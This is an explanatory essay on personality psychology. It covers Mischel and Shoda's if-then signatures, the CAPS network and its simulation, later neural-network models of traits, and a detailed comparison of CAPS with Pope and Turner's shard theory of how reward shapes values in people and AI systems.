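*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) examines whether a pattern comes from the person or from the people they spend time with. It distinguishes situation contact (what people encounter) from construal (how they interpret it). In the first of its two studies, 186 students met in small online groups once a week for six weeks. Research assistants followed a set procedure, with friendly topics in the first three sessions and moral dilemmas in the last three, so that everyone had similar encounters.

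The researchers then tested whether one slope for everyone or a separate slope for each person fit the data better. Separate slopes fit better for 28 of the 40 combinations of a Big Five state and a DIAMONDS feature, so people reacted differently even when their surroundings were much alike. The other twelve combinations mostly involved adversity, mating and deception, which the students rarely perceived in these sessions, so there was little evidence of how each student reacted to them.

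The second study collected 72,211 reports from the daily lives of 1,596 people. The average link between a feature and a state depended on whom people were with, where they were and what they were doing, and some links reversed direction. "If the situation is sociable, then she talks" may therefore be too coarse a description. The same person may behave differently at a dinner with friends and a meeting at work, even if the two are equally sociable.

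Most of this recent evidence is weakened by its reliance on a single method. *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's description of a project that Niclas Kuper began in 2024, notes that earlier work on contingencies used one method almost exclusively, often self-report. In self-reports, a person who uses the ends of every rating scale will appear to react strongly to everything. Kuper's project uses several methods to study reactions in social situations. The camp study remains unusual because observers recorded both what happened to people and what they did, over weeks of ordinary life.

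### What does a pattern add to an average?

The correlation between two profiles ignores a person's average level, so its square is roughly the share of the remaining variation across situations that one set of observations predicts in another. At the camp, this share was about 22 per cent for verbal aggression (.47²), 17 per cent for compliance, 8 per cent for whining and 4 per cent for prosocial talk.

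Suppose that children's average levels explained a quarter of the differences between them in any one situation. For verbal aggression, adding their patterns would raise this to

.25 + (.22 × .75) = .42

or 42 per cent. For prosocial talk, it would go from 25 to 28 per cent. The first is a substantial improvement, and the second would hardly repay 167 hours of watching.

These figures concern a child's rate over half a summer, and a single event is much harder to predict. Take Leo again, and suppose a counsellor wants to know how likely he is to snap at the next child who comes over to play. The camp average is 6 per cent. Leo's standard scores average +0.7, which suggests a rate of about 9 per cent. His own rate in the first set of encounters was 16 per cent, but part of that was probably chance. If we trust 47 per cent of the distance between his score for friendly approaches and his overall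 average, the forecast is

0.7 + .47 × (2.5 − 0.7) = 1.55 standard deviations above the camp average

or about 12 per cent. Knowing Leo's pattern has raised the estimate from 9 to 12 per cent. A counsellor who expected an outburst every time would be wrong on seven occasions out of eight.

For someone who behaves much the same way in every situation, an average may be enough to predict their behaviour. Mischel and Shoda point out that the more a person's behaviour follows a stable if-then pattern, the less consistent it should be across situations, so these patterns are most useful for people whose averages are most misleading.

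It is less clear whether these patterns help predict how people fare in life. In one study, the way employees' personalities varied with the situation predicted their supervisors' ratings of their work six months later. Another team measured several kinds of variability and found only a few links with later outcomes, and these differed between the laboratory and daily life. Psychologists have no evidence on patterns comparable to the large reviews of traits and life outcomes.

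An average is also much quicker to obtain. A five-minute questionnaire gives a fair estimate of someone's general level of extraversion, whereas a useful profile takes weeks of observation in each kind of situation. An employer with two hundred applicants will sensibly use the questionnaire. For a therapist who sees one child every week, the profile may be worth the effort, because it shows in which situations the child needs help.

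### From patterns to motives

If Lena is warm towards her professors and cold towards her fellow students, most people will suspect that she wants something from the professors, rather than conclude that she is moderately friendly. If she is instead cold towards her professors and warm towards the students, she may seem to resent authority, although her average friendliness is the same.

Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005), in *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception*, tested whether observers use if-then patterns to judge personality. In their first study, people linked each of five common trait words, including "friendly" and "shy", with a characteristic if-then pattern. In the second, participants learned about someone's stable pattern and used it to judge that person's motives and traits. The analysis indicated that they inferred the motives first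 and then used them to judge the traits. A third study examined whether observers also use such patterns to judge people on the Big Five.

These results complicate Funder's view that trait words usually describe how someone acts in general. To most people, "shy" suggests someone who goes quiet among strangers but may chatter at home, rather than someone who talks little on average. If many trait words contain an "if" like this, everyday talk about traits already includes part of what Mischel accused trait psychologists of leaving out. The descriptions that children and staff gave at the camp also support this, since they included conditions about teasing and glasses.

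But observers who are good at interpreting patterns may not be good at finding them. In the second study, Kammrath and colleagues told people about a stable pattern, whereas in real life an observer has to pick it out from a few noisy encounters. Observers may also exaggerate a pattern in memory, as Newcomb's counsellors exaggerated consistency. Someone who has seen Lena snub two students and smile at one professor has very little evidence about her motives, even if their explanation fits what they saw.

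Even when a pattern is real, the motive behind it is hard to infer. Child 9's outbursts after warnings might come from fear of punishment, anger at unfairness or a wish to impress the children watching. Each motive would produce the same bar on the graph, but they lead to different predictions. If he wants to impress his peers, he should be calmer when an adult warns him in private.

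## How does the CAPS network turn a situation into behaviour?

Mischel and Shoda proposed CAPS to explain what happens between a warning and an outburst like Child 9's. In their network, an event switches on some thoughts, feelings and goals, these switch others on or off, and the activity eventually reaches a plan of action.

The network consists of five kinds of cognitive-affective units: encodings; expectancies and beliefs; affects; goals and values; and competencies and self-regulatory plans. These are Mischel's 1973 person variables, with affects added and competencies and self-regulatory plans combined into one category.

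When an adult warns Child 9, he may see the warning as a humiliation, expect the adult to punish him anyway, and feel his heart race. He may want the other children's respect, and he may know plenty of insults but no way to calm himself down. His wish for respect will make him shout only if he also sees the warning as a humiliation and thinks that shouting will help.

### In the waiting room

Mischel and Shoda give the example of a person waiting for the results of medical tests. Some features of the situation make her see a threat to her health and feel anxious. Anxiety makes her look for more signs of danger, such as in a nurse's expression, which strengthens her sense of threat. This sense of threat activates a belief that she can do nothing about it, which makes her more anxious and leads her to expect bad news. Her anxiety and expectations then activate several defensive plans at once,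 some more strongly than others.

Much of this happens at the same time. Because anxiety and the sense of threat increase each other, she may keep worrying for an hour even if nothing in the room changes.

A man in the next chair might see the same threat but believe that doctors can treat whatever they find. If that belief inhibits his anxiety, he may read a magazine. He is as capable of anxiety as she is, and she may have heard the same facts about treatment, but the threat activates different units in each of them. Mischel and Shoda assume that people differ both in how easily particular thoughts and feelings become active and in how these are connected. The connections are meant to represent how one thought or feeling affects another, not nerve fibres, and a unit need not correspond to one place in the brain.

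The features that activate units can also come from inside a person. Someone may react to feeling lonely or to an imagined argument. Even the effect of an external event depends partly on how the person interprets it. For example, a teenager who has milk spilled on him in the cafeteria queue may take it as teasing.

Some experimental evidence supports this last step. Mischel and Shoda describe studies in which four-year-olds had to wait for a treat such as pretzels. Children found it very hard to wait when they thought about the crunchy, salty taste, but easy when they thought of the pretzels as little logs. The treat was the same in both cases, so the way the children thought about it must have made the difference.

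### How can behaviour change while personality stays the same?

Mischel and Shoda distinguish the structure of the personality system, which is its units and the connections between them, from its state, which is the pattern of units active at a given moment. A new situation changes the state immediately, but the structure stays much the same unless learning, development or a biochemical change alters it.

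Suppose a woman becomes irritated whenever she thinks people are ignoring her, while a male colleague becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. In a quiet office, she will be irritable and he will be content. At a chatty lunch, their moods will be reversed, though neither's personality has changed.

On this account, therapy has to change the connections. A therapist might help the woman interpret silence as concentration, so that it no longer makes her think people are ignoring her. Simply encouraging her to express her anger could strengthen the existing connection.

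The same office never puts her in exactly the same state twice, because her mood and thoughts differ each time she arrives. So even a complete record of external events would not predict her behaviour perfectly. This is plausible, but a psychologist could easily use it to excuse a failed prediction, as with the person variables of 1973.

Behaviour also affects later situations. Mischel and Shoda discuss people who are unusually sensitive to rejection and react to small signs of it by becoming angry or controlling. This may drive a partner away, which exposes them to more rejection. An if-then pattern may therefore persist partly because the person keeps recreating the situation that triggers it.

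### A hundred simulated people

Mischel and Shoda wrote a small computer simulation to show that such a system could produce stable patterns. It had 100 imaginary people, each with four units that could respond to six features of a situation. The four units fed into a fifth, which stood for friendly behaviour. There were fifteen situations, one for each possible pair of features.

Each person had 28 connection weights: 24 from the features to the four units, and four from those units to friendly behaviour. The program drew every weight at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then left it fixed. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. These are the weights of the first simulated person:

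| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.56 | 0.24 |
| Feature 2 | −0.06 | −0.62 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Feature 3 | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Feature 4 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| Feature 5 | −0.42 | 1.28 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Feature 6 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.12 | 1.06 |
| Effect on friendly behaviour | 0.20 | −0.56 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

A unit in Person 1's network is on, and counts as 1, if the weights it receives from the features present add up to more than zero. Otherwise it is off and counts as 0. Adding up the last row for the units that are on gives Person 1's behaviour.

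Take a situation with features 2 and 3. Unit 1 receives −0.06 + 0.31 = 0.25, so it is on. Unit 2 receives −0.62 − 0.38 = −1.00, so it is off. Units 3 and 4 receive 0.18 and 0.07, so both are on. The level of friendly behaviour is

0.20 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.82

In a situation with features 1 and 5, the four units receive −0.71, 1.34, −0.46 and 0.09. Only units 2 and 4 are on, which gives

−0.56 + 0.55 = −0.01

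So Person 1 is very friendly in the first situation and not friendly in the second, although all 28 weights are the same in both. Across the fifteen situations, the friendliness level ranges from −0.01 to 1.82 and averages 0.95.

The program also added a random amount to the level of friendly behaviour each time, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This stood for passing influences and for differences in how people carry out their plans. Without it, each person would have behaved identically whenever a situation recurred. Mischel and Shoda put each simulated person through the fifteen situations twice and correlated the two profiles. The mean correlation was .66, and 90 of the 100 people had correlations above .20. Person 1's was .83, while another person whose profile appears in the paper had only .13.

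One can check Person 1's figure from the weights. Her level of friendliness has a variance of about 0.44 across the fifteen situations, and the noise has a variance of 0.3², or 0.09. The expected correlation between two profiles is roughly the stable share of the total:

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.09) = .83

### An average without a trait

The simulated people also differed in elevation, meaning that some were friendlier than others on average. Their rank order was somewhat consistent from one situation to another. But no unit represented general friendliness, and the program contained no instruction to make some people friendlier than others.

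People could show the stable averages that Epstein and Fleeson found without having a component inside them for each trait. The simulated people have no friendliness component, yet a psychologist who observed them for long enough would find the same kind of averages. One can therefore accept the evidence for traits as descriptions of behaviour while rejecting them as parts of the mechanism that produces it. The simulation doesn't show that real people work this way.

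Person 1's average friendliness comes partly from unit 4, which is on in fourteen of the fifteen situations and adds 0.55 to her friendliness each time. A trait psychologist could fairly say that this unit is effectively her trait of friendliness. Mischel and Shoda could answer that the unit does not have the same effect in everyone. If unit 4 were the thought that other people are watching, it might make Person 1 friendlier and make somebody else withdraw, whereas a trait of friendliness is supposed to make everyone who has it friendlier.

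A unit affects behaviour only when it is on, and it tends to push a given person the same way in every situation that turns it on. People whose four units mostly favour friendly behaviour will therefore be friendly in most situations. In a typical situation, the stable differences between simulated people have a variance of 0.50, and noise adds 0.09. The average covariance between two situations is about 0.30, so the expected cross-situational correlation is roughly .5, far above the .13 found at Carleton College.

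The exact figure depends on how the program codes a unit that is off. If it counted as −1 instead of 0, the expected correlation would drop to about .17, much closer to the human data. Mischel and Shoda report that other ways of adding up inputs and setting thresholds gave essentially the same results. That is reasonable if they mean that both averages and patterns appear, but the balance between them can vary a great deal.

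### What can the simulation prove?

The size of the .66 means little, as Mischel and Shoda point out, because it depends on how much noise they added. Averaged over many simulated people, the variance due to stable patterns is about 0.20. With a noise variance of 0.09, that implies a correlation of about .69, close to the published .66. Halving the standard deviation of the noise would raise the correlation to about .90, and doubling it would lower it to about .36. We therefore can't use the simulation to judge whether the .47 for verbal aggression at the summer camp is high or low. It does support the weaker claim that the average correlation should be above zero, unless noise accounts for nearly all the variance.

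The network's many adjustable weights are a harder problem. Each simulated person has 28, while a camper's profile had only five points. Someone who chose the weights after seeing a profile could come close to matching almost any five-point profile, so we would learn little about the child from a good fit. The full theory is even more flexible, because it puts no limit on the number of units.

Mischel and Shoda drew the network's weights at random and looked at what kind of behaviour usually followed. This answers the objection that they chose the weights to fit the data, but it doesn't make the theory easier to test on a real person.

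For that purpose, they proposed mapping one area of life at a time. To study how women respond to information about their risk of breast cancer, for example, researchers would first list the beliefs, feelings and plans that the information is likely to activate, then look for the connections between them that distinguish one woman, or one group of women, from another. Listing these units in advance at least limits which ones a psychologist can use to explain the behaviour afterwards.

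Sensitivity to rejection shows how such a theory could be proved wrong. Under the model, people who readily expect rejection should be unusually angry when a partner pays attention to someone else, but unusually caring towards a new partner who is not yet committed to them. A researcher could measure people's expectations first and then observe them in both situations. If those who readily expect rejection were unusually angry in both situations, or in neither, the proposed pattern would be wrong.

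The simulation also omits much of the theory. Its four units affect the behaviour unit but never each other, so it has nothing like the loop between anxiety and perceived threat in the waiting room. Its results therefore do not depend on the relations among units, which Mischel and Shoda consider the core of personality. The simulated people do not learn, remember their last encounter or change the situations they meet.

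### Is CAPS just common sense?

Without its technical terms, much of the model resembles the way people ordinarily explain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates the units into beliefs about how to get things, desires, goals, plans and general mental abilities. For example, someone who is afraid of rats, believes they carry disease and wants to stay healthy will run away when one lands on his bed.

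The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that CAPS did no more than "re-label common sense concepts with jargon". *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character? (2016)* similarly argues that the model redescribes platitudes of everyday psychology, though it also finds supporting evidence for them.

This doesn't make CAPS false, since a theory of personality ought to include people's beliefs, desires and fears if their behaviour depends on them. But it is a good objection to treating the list of units as a discovery. The claim about averages is less obvious. People tend to explain a friendly person's behaviour by saying that she is friendly, and the simulation shows in detail how the same average behaviour could arise without a friendliness component.

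CAPS also leaves open how broad people's characteristics are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a connected cluster of units could itself count as a character trait. A cluster concerned with fairness would be a fairly broad trait if it became active at work, at home and among strangers, but a narrow one if it became active only in court. The architecture doesn't favour either possibility, so Harman and Doris could accept most of CAPS and still deny that most people are virtuous.

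### Later networks put the traits back

Brown (2017), in *The Dynamics of Affect*, credits CAPS with being one of the first neural-network models of how personality works, but objects that its units are only loosely organised. The model doesn't explain how differences between people form broad traits. In a network with purely random weights, nothing would make talkative people also tend to be cheerful, as extraverts are.

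Later researchers put traits back in different ways. Poznanski and Thagard's 2005 model included units for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Brown found that the model reproduced some familiar facts, such as that different people act differently in the same situation. But it can't explain where extraversion comes from, because extraversion is built into it from the start.

Stephen Read, Lynn Miller and their colleagues instead treated traits as settings that affect a whole group of goals. *Virtual Personalities* describes a network with one system for approaching good things, another for avoiding bad things, and a third that controls how strongly the first two are inhibited. Changing these settings and the situations produced patterns resembling the Big Five. In *A neural network model of the structure and dynamics of human personality* (2010), people differ in how sensitive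 each system is, how active particular motives usually are, and how strong inhibition is.

Someone with a sensitive approach system might respond more than other people to a party, a promotion and a bet, because all three offer a reward. She could still behave very differently at the party and at work, where different goals are active. In *The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model*, Read, Brown and colleagues (2018) say their model explains this large variation within a person. A shared approach system produces broad averages with fewer assumptions than 28 unrelated weights, and it gives trait psychologists a mechanism to look for. *A runnable neural network model of the structure and dynamics* goes on to place simulated individuals in a virtual environment built with a video game engine.

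*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior (2026)* simulates human behaviour with language models by drawing on the CAPS distinction between a stable personal structure and what a particular situation activates.

Few earlier networks had to match real data. Brown found only one that modelled data from studies of individual differences in behaviour, Quek and Moskowitz's 2007 network, which learned how dominant or submissive people were with bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Brown then used her own model to simulate three published studies of personality and emotion. Across the studies, the median correlation between the real and simulated effect sizes was .73. Matching published results is a much harder test than the one Mischel and Shoda set themselves, although the results of the original studies were already known.

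Brown also describes simulations by Alan Pickering that should make both sides of the debate cautious. Pickering gave imaginary people different sensitivities to reward and punishment, then increased the reward. Those with medium sensitivity to reward changed most, so the straight-line correlation between sensitivity and change was close to zero. When he doubled the strength of all the rewards and punishments, the correlation became negative. Sensitivity to reward was a real and lasting property of these people, but a psychologist relying on the correlation would have concluded from the first simulation that it made no difference, and from the second that it made people less responsive to reward.

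## How closely do shard theory's values match CAPS?

Mischel and Shoda drew the weights in their simulation at random and never changed them. In a real person, something must create the connections between a situation and the thoughts it sets off. Shard theory is mainly an account of how reward could create them.

In 2022 Quintin Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They published shard theory as an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of the essay is about humans, because Pope and Turner regard human development as the only known process that reliably produces agents who care about one another.

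### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions, which they consider fairly mainstream:

- Genes lay out the large-scale plan of the brain, but the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random. A baby has to learn most of what her cortex will later do.
- The brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive, and adjusts when it is wrong. This gradually builds a world model, which is the person's picture of what is around her and what would happen if she acted in various ways.
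- The brain has an inborn reward system. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so that they are more likely to occur again in similar contexts.

Pope and Turner use the first assumption to argue that genes cannot specify most values directly. To make people afraid of death, for example, the genes would have to build a circuit that recognises thoughts about death. But each child learns the concept of death for herself, and her brain may represent it almost anywhere. AI researchers have a similar problem when they try to find where a trained neural network represents trees. Pope and Turner conclude that genes must rely on cruder signals, such as a reward for tasting sugar, and that people develop most of their values by learning from those signals.

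### The baby and the juice pouch

Suppose the genes provide a reward for tasting sugar when hungry. A hungry baby happens to grab a pouch of apple juice in front of her and sips it. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity had just moved her arm. After several repetitions, she has a simple rule: "IF juice pouch detected in center of visual field, THEN move arm towards pouch." At this stage she has little more than reflexes, and juice behind her back doesn't affect what she does.

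Her world model then improves, and she begins to keep track of things she can't see. One day she happens to turn round when she knows there is juice behind her. She sees the pouch, grabs it as before, and drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Eventually, believing there is juice behind her is enough to make her turn. Later she learns to plan, and favours whichever movements she expects to lead to juice.

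Pope and Turner call the result a juice shard. They define a shard as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". The rule about a pouch in view and the habit of turning round are two components, or subshards, of the juice shard. They belong to the same shard because the same kind of reward strengthened both.

In this definition, "context" means the mental context that reaches a circuit in the brain. A circuit receives signals only from other parts of the brain, and these signals determine whether it becomes active. Its context can therefore include a memory or a pang of hunger. If two babies sit in the same room and see the same wall, but only one believes there is juice behind her, their juice shards are in different contexts.

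Pope and Turner expect a shard to be most active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. Most of their explanations of human behaviour depend on this claim.

### How shards compete

The baby also likes being near her father, but she can crawl in only one direction at a time. Pope and Turner describe how she settles on one plan as a kind of bidding, in which each active shard supports plans that lead to what it favours and may oppose plans that don't. They mean this as a metaphor and don't think a shard is a small person with its own beliefs. When a reader asked about this, Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards share a world model with the other shards.

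The essay gives no formula for bidding, but a simple one would be

support for a plan = Σ (activity of shard) × (amount of what it favours that the plan should bring)

Suppose that the activity of the father shard is always 0.5, while that of the juice shard is 0.8 when the baby is hungry and 0.3 when she has just eaten. If each plan brings either all or none of what a shard favours, the support for her two options is as follows:

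| Situation | Crawl to the table | Crawl to her father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry, juice on the table | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, juice on the table | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, father holding the juice | 0 | 1.3 |

She crawls to the table in the first situation and to her father in the other two. In the second, she does so because the activity of a shard has changed. In the third, both shards are as active as in the first, and only her belief about where the juice is has changed. She would then crawl to her father even if he had never given her juice before. A shard can therefore produce behaviour that nobody has ever rewarded, as long as she can predict the result.

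The juice shard favours juice rather than the reward it brings, because the thoughts that led to the reward were about pouches and arms, not about a sugar-detecting circuit in the baby's brain. Pope and Turner think this helps explain why most people wouldn't want an electrode that stimulated their reward system directly. Someone who loves juice might refuse the electrode because she expects it would make her drink less juice.

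### Drowning children, Milgram and sunflowers

The philosopher Peter Singer asks us to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save the child, but few would give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this difference to how people learn to help. People mostly receive the rewards for helping, such as a child's smile, face to face. Seeing a child in danger therefore activates the relevant shard strongly, while merely knowing about a distant one activates it weakly.

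This is plausible, but the two cases also differ in other ways. Someone at the pond can be sure that the child needs help and that nobody else is about to provide it, while a donor has to trust a charity. To test the explanation, a researcher could look for people who were mostly rewarded for helping others at a distance, perhaps because they grew up exchanging letters with a child their family sponsored. If the explanation is right, these people should be unusually willing to help strangers they can't see.

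Pope and Turner explain Milgram's results in a similar way. Parents and teachers reward children for obeying, so most people develop shards for obedience and cooperation, which are especially active around authority figures such as a scientist running an official-looking experiment. This explanation fits the drop in obedience when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, which weakened the context for obedience, and when the learner was closer, which strengthened the context for compassion. But Pope and Turner admit that they couldn't have predicted how many people would obey. They also can't say why about a third of the volunteers refused without knowing how those people's histories differed from everyone else's.

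Pope and Turner use an example to show that shard theory can't explain every possible behavior. This matters because a theory that explains so much after the event may be able to explain anything. Their example is the claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. People have no history of reward for being timid near sunflowers, so they shouldn't have a shard that makes them timid there.

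The example shows that shard theory can rule something out, but almost any theory of behaviour would also predict that sunflowers don't make people timid. The prediction is also only about people in general. If one man did become timid among sunflowers, a shard theorist could suppose that he got lost in a field of them as a child and found that keeping quiet made him feel safer. The theory can rule out a habit in a particular person only if the researcher already knows that person's history. CAPS has a similar weakness when a psychologist chooses the beliefs and goals after seeing the behaviour.

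### The two theories side by side

| | CAPS | Shard theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic unit | One interpretation, belief, feeling, goal or plan | A group of computations that similar rewards have strengthened |
| What activates it | Features of the situation as the person sees it, and other active units | The mental context that reaches the circuit |
| How units combine | They excite or inhibit one another, and some activate plans | They support or oppose plans according to the results the person expects |
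| What stays the same | The units and their connections, unless learning, development or biochemical changes alter them | The learned circuits, until further learning alters them |
| Where the structure comes from | Experience, together with genes and temperament | Mainly reward and prediction, acting on wiring that starts out largely random |
| What counts as a value | An outcome that the person wants or wants to avoid | Any contextual influence on a decision |
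| What it was built to explain | Why each person's behaviour varies across situations in a stable way | How people, and perhaps AI systems, come to want things |

The second row is the closest match. In both theories, the situation that matters is the one the person believes they are in, and hunger or a memory can be part of it. Both also distinguish a lasting structure from the part of it that is active at a given moment.

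As a result, both theories can explain some of the same odd behaviour. Pope and Turner give the example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle so that she won't be tempted. If she always weighed sweets against health the same way, she could walk down the aisle and decide not to buy any. Avoiding it makes sense if seeing the sweets would give her liking for them more influence over the decision. Mischel and Shoda similarly write that people who know their own if-then patterns can control their behaviour by choosing which situations to enter.

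Mischel and Shoda, like Turner, reject the idea that a person has one true set of preferences beneath her inconsistent choices. Mischel and Shoda argue that decisions do not merely reflect "a simple arithmetic of expected utility calculations". They describe men who are very sensitive to rejection and may be violent towards a partner in one situation but exceptionally tender in another. They consider both sides of such a man equally genuine, so they think it is a mistake to ask which is the real one.

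Both theories also describe patterns that keep themselves going. In Turner's example, someone who likes bananas eats more of them, and the reward strengthens the liking. The relationships that Mischel and Shoda describe are harder to explain by reward, because the man's violence makes the rejection he fears more likely. But Mischel and Shoda add that tender reunions after violent fights may reinforce the relationship. A shard theorist could say that a small reward soon after the fight strengthens the habit more than the distant loss of the partner weakens it.

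### Is a shard a cognitive-affective unit?

The juice shard contains a rule for moving an arm, a habit of turning round and a tendency to favour certain plans. In CAPS, these would be several units, so a shard is more like what Mischel and Shoda call a processing structure, a group of thoughts, feelings and strategies that certain features of a situation activate together. Sensitivity to rejection is one example of such a structure.

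Even so, Mischel and Shoda group thoughts and feelings by how they affect one another now, whereas Pope and Turner group computations by the rewards that strengthened them in the past. Suppose Jonas works hard for good marks partly because his mother praises him for them and partly to avoid arguments with his father. If the thoughts involved now always activate one another, they form a single structure in CAPS. In shard theory, they could form one shard or two, depending on how similar the rewards behind a single shard must be, which Pope and Turner do not specify.

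CAPS and shard theory also classify beliefs differently. The man in the waiting room stayed calm because he believed that doctors could treat whatever they found. This belief is part of his personality in CAPS, just as his goals are, but in shard theory it belongs to his world model, and he may want exactly what the anxious woman next to him wants.

One reader of the essay doubted that beliefs and wants are this separate. People remember more bad things when upset than when happy, so different shards may in effect rely on different beliefs about the world. If so, shard theory would be closer to CAPS, in which the woman's anxiety itself leads her to expect bad news.

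In terminology, CAPS and shard theory differ most in what they call a value. In CAPS, Jonas's wish for a good mark is a goal or value, his fear of failing is an affect, and his rule against taking a friend's belongings is a self-regulatory plan. In shard theory, all three are values if they influence his decisions. Another reader pointed out that philosophers would classify most of these as desires, since a person can believe that something is good without being motivated to bring it about. One reply was that an AI system that said human flourishing was good but was not motivated to promote it would not value it in the sense that matters for safety.

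Shard theory can reasonably define a value as any contextual influence on decisions, but doing so makes one of its main claims, that values depend on context, partly true by definition. Even a woman who told the truth everywhere would have an honesty value in this sense, and its context would be any occasion for lying. The theory also claims that a value has more influence the more closely a context resembles those of past reward, and this further claim could turn out to be false.

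### What the camp researchers subtracted

Most of the human examples in Pope and Turner's essay are things nearly everyone does, such as caring more about a child they can see. The camp researchers removed such shared patterns from their data by measuring each child against the camp average.

The evidence for the two theories therefore mostly concerns different facts. The essay's examples correspond to the camp averages, while CAPS is meant to explain individual departures from those averages, such as Leo snapping at children who come over to play.

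Shard theory could be extended to Leo. Perhaps friendly boys at his last school usually turned out to be mocking him, and snapping at them made them go away. The relief would have strengthened his habit of snapping, and a friendly approach at camp would then activate it. This explains why Leo differs from the other campers, but only by assuming a particular history. Nobody recorded the campers' earlier lives in enough detail to check, and Pope and Turner have not compared real people's reward histories with their if-then signatures.

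CAPS explains less about where Leo's goals come from. Mischel and Shoda attribute them in general terms to his experience and biology. Shard theory is meant to fill this gap and has a broader scope. The overview *Shard Theory*, which a research group called Team Shard produced in 2022, describes the aim as explaining how any reinforcement-learning agent's learned values depend on its reinforcement schedule, meaning what it was rewarded for and when. The agent can be a person or a trained AI model.

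This ambition explains why the two theories treat biology differently. Mischel and Shoda expect genes and temperament, such as how irritable or active a child is, to influence both the average level of her behaviour and the shape of her profile. Pope and Turner also allow genes to have indirect effects, for example through the reward system, but they want to explain as much as possible with a few simple mechanisms. If a person's values depended on many specific inborn drives, we could learn much less from human development about how to train an AI system that lacks those drives.

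A reader of the essay raised two cases that inborn drives seem to explain better. Hormonal changes during pregnancy prepare some female animals to groom and care for their young as soon as they give birth, even if they have never cared for young before. Rats that are short of salt develop an appetite for it. In one well-known experiment, rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled an unpleasantly salty solution. The first time they were short of salt, they went eagerly to the lever before they had tasted the solution in that state.

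Past reward can't easily explain this, because the solution had never been rewarding. Mischel and Shoda could treat the lack of salt as an internal feature that changes what the lever means to the rat. CAPS can easily accommodate the result because it hardly limits what such features can do. The result is a more serious problem for shard theory, whose claims about how wants arise are more specific.

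### Two explanations of a shouting girl

Mischel's social learning theory and shard theory similarly explain why the girl shouts in the playground, where shouting gets her the ball, but not at home. In shard theory, getting the ball strengthens the thoughts that led her to shout, in a context that includes the playground and the other children.

The accounts differ on what she has learned. In Mischel's, she has mainly learned what to expect if she shouts. In shard theory, the reward first strengthens a tendency to shout, and she starts to consult her expectations only later.

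Suppose a new teacher announces that anyone who shouts must sit out the game. A girl who believes him and acts on her expectations should stop at once, while a girl with only a simple learned reflex should go on shouting until enough games without the ball have weakened the reflex. But a girl with a more developed shard would also stop at once, because she can foresee the result. The two theories therefore mostly disagree about infants and about habits people carry out without thinking.

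Social learning theory also covers learning by watching. A girl who sees someone else get the ball by shouting may try it herself, although nobody has rewarded her for it. Pope and Turner acknowledge that people acquire values from their culture, from imitating others and from reflecting on morality, but they leave these processes out of the basic theory. Imitation is a large omission from a theory of human values, since children pick up much of their language, manners and religion from the people around them.

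ErisApprentice (2024) makes a related criticism in *Shard Theory*, which compares the theory with research on how people learn. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which a person or animal learns to associate a signal with what follows it. But the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular contexts. For example, the girl might come to think of herself as someone who plays fair, and stop shouting in the playground, at the park and at her cousins' house at the same time. The more people learn in this way, the less their values should depend on the places where those values were first rewarded.

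Neither theory predicts exactly how far a habit will spread. Mischel expects people to behave alike in two situations only if the situations are equivalent in meaning to them, and Pope and Turner expect a shard to be active in contexts similar to those that strengthened it. The park may seem just like the school playground to one girl and quite different to another. Unless a researcher can measure the similarity before watching the girls, almost any result would fit, because the researcher could call the two places similar if a girl shouts in both and different if she shouts only on the playground.

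### Did Mischel influence shard theory?

There is no sign that shard theory developed from Mischel's work, though that work came first and much of it reaches similar conclusions. Pope and Turner's essay discusses Milgram, the brain and reinforcement learning, but does not cite Mischel or Shoda. According to CHAI, the theory started from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the view that the brain works largely by making predictions.

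The name also has a different source, the phrase "shard of desire" in an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Turner says he suggested the name when he realised that human values are influences on decisions that depend on context. Some of Mischel's ideas may still have reached Turner or Pope indirectly, through a psychology course or a popular book.

The two theories share some origins. Mischel and Shoda modelled CAPS on the neural networks that became popular among psychologists in the 1980s, in which many simple units work at once and knowledge is stored in the connections between them. AI researchers later developed much larger networks of this kind. Social learning theory and reinforcement learning both go back to research on how animals learn from reward. The term "reinforcement schedule" comes from B. F. Skinner's laboratory, which used it long before AI researchers did.

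The most pointed criticism in the comments on the essay was about originality. The critic accepted that most of its claims were at least roughly true, but wrote that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". They said most had already appeared in research on predictive processing, or in models that treat the mind as a group of interacting agents. To the critic, the new claims, such as the one about what genes cannot specify, seemed somewhat confused. The critic also complained that the new terminology made it hard for AI researchers to find the older work and for people in other fields to contribute.

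Other readers noticed further resemblances. One mentioned a description of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in which parts of the brain make "bids" for behaviours such as fleeing or mating, and another part lets the strongest bid through. Another mentioned a 1999 reinforcement learning paper on "options", learned routines that a higher-level controller can switch on and off.

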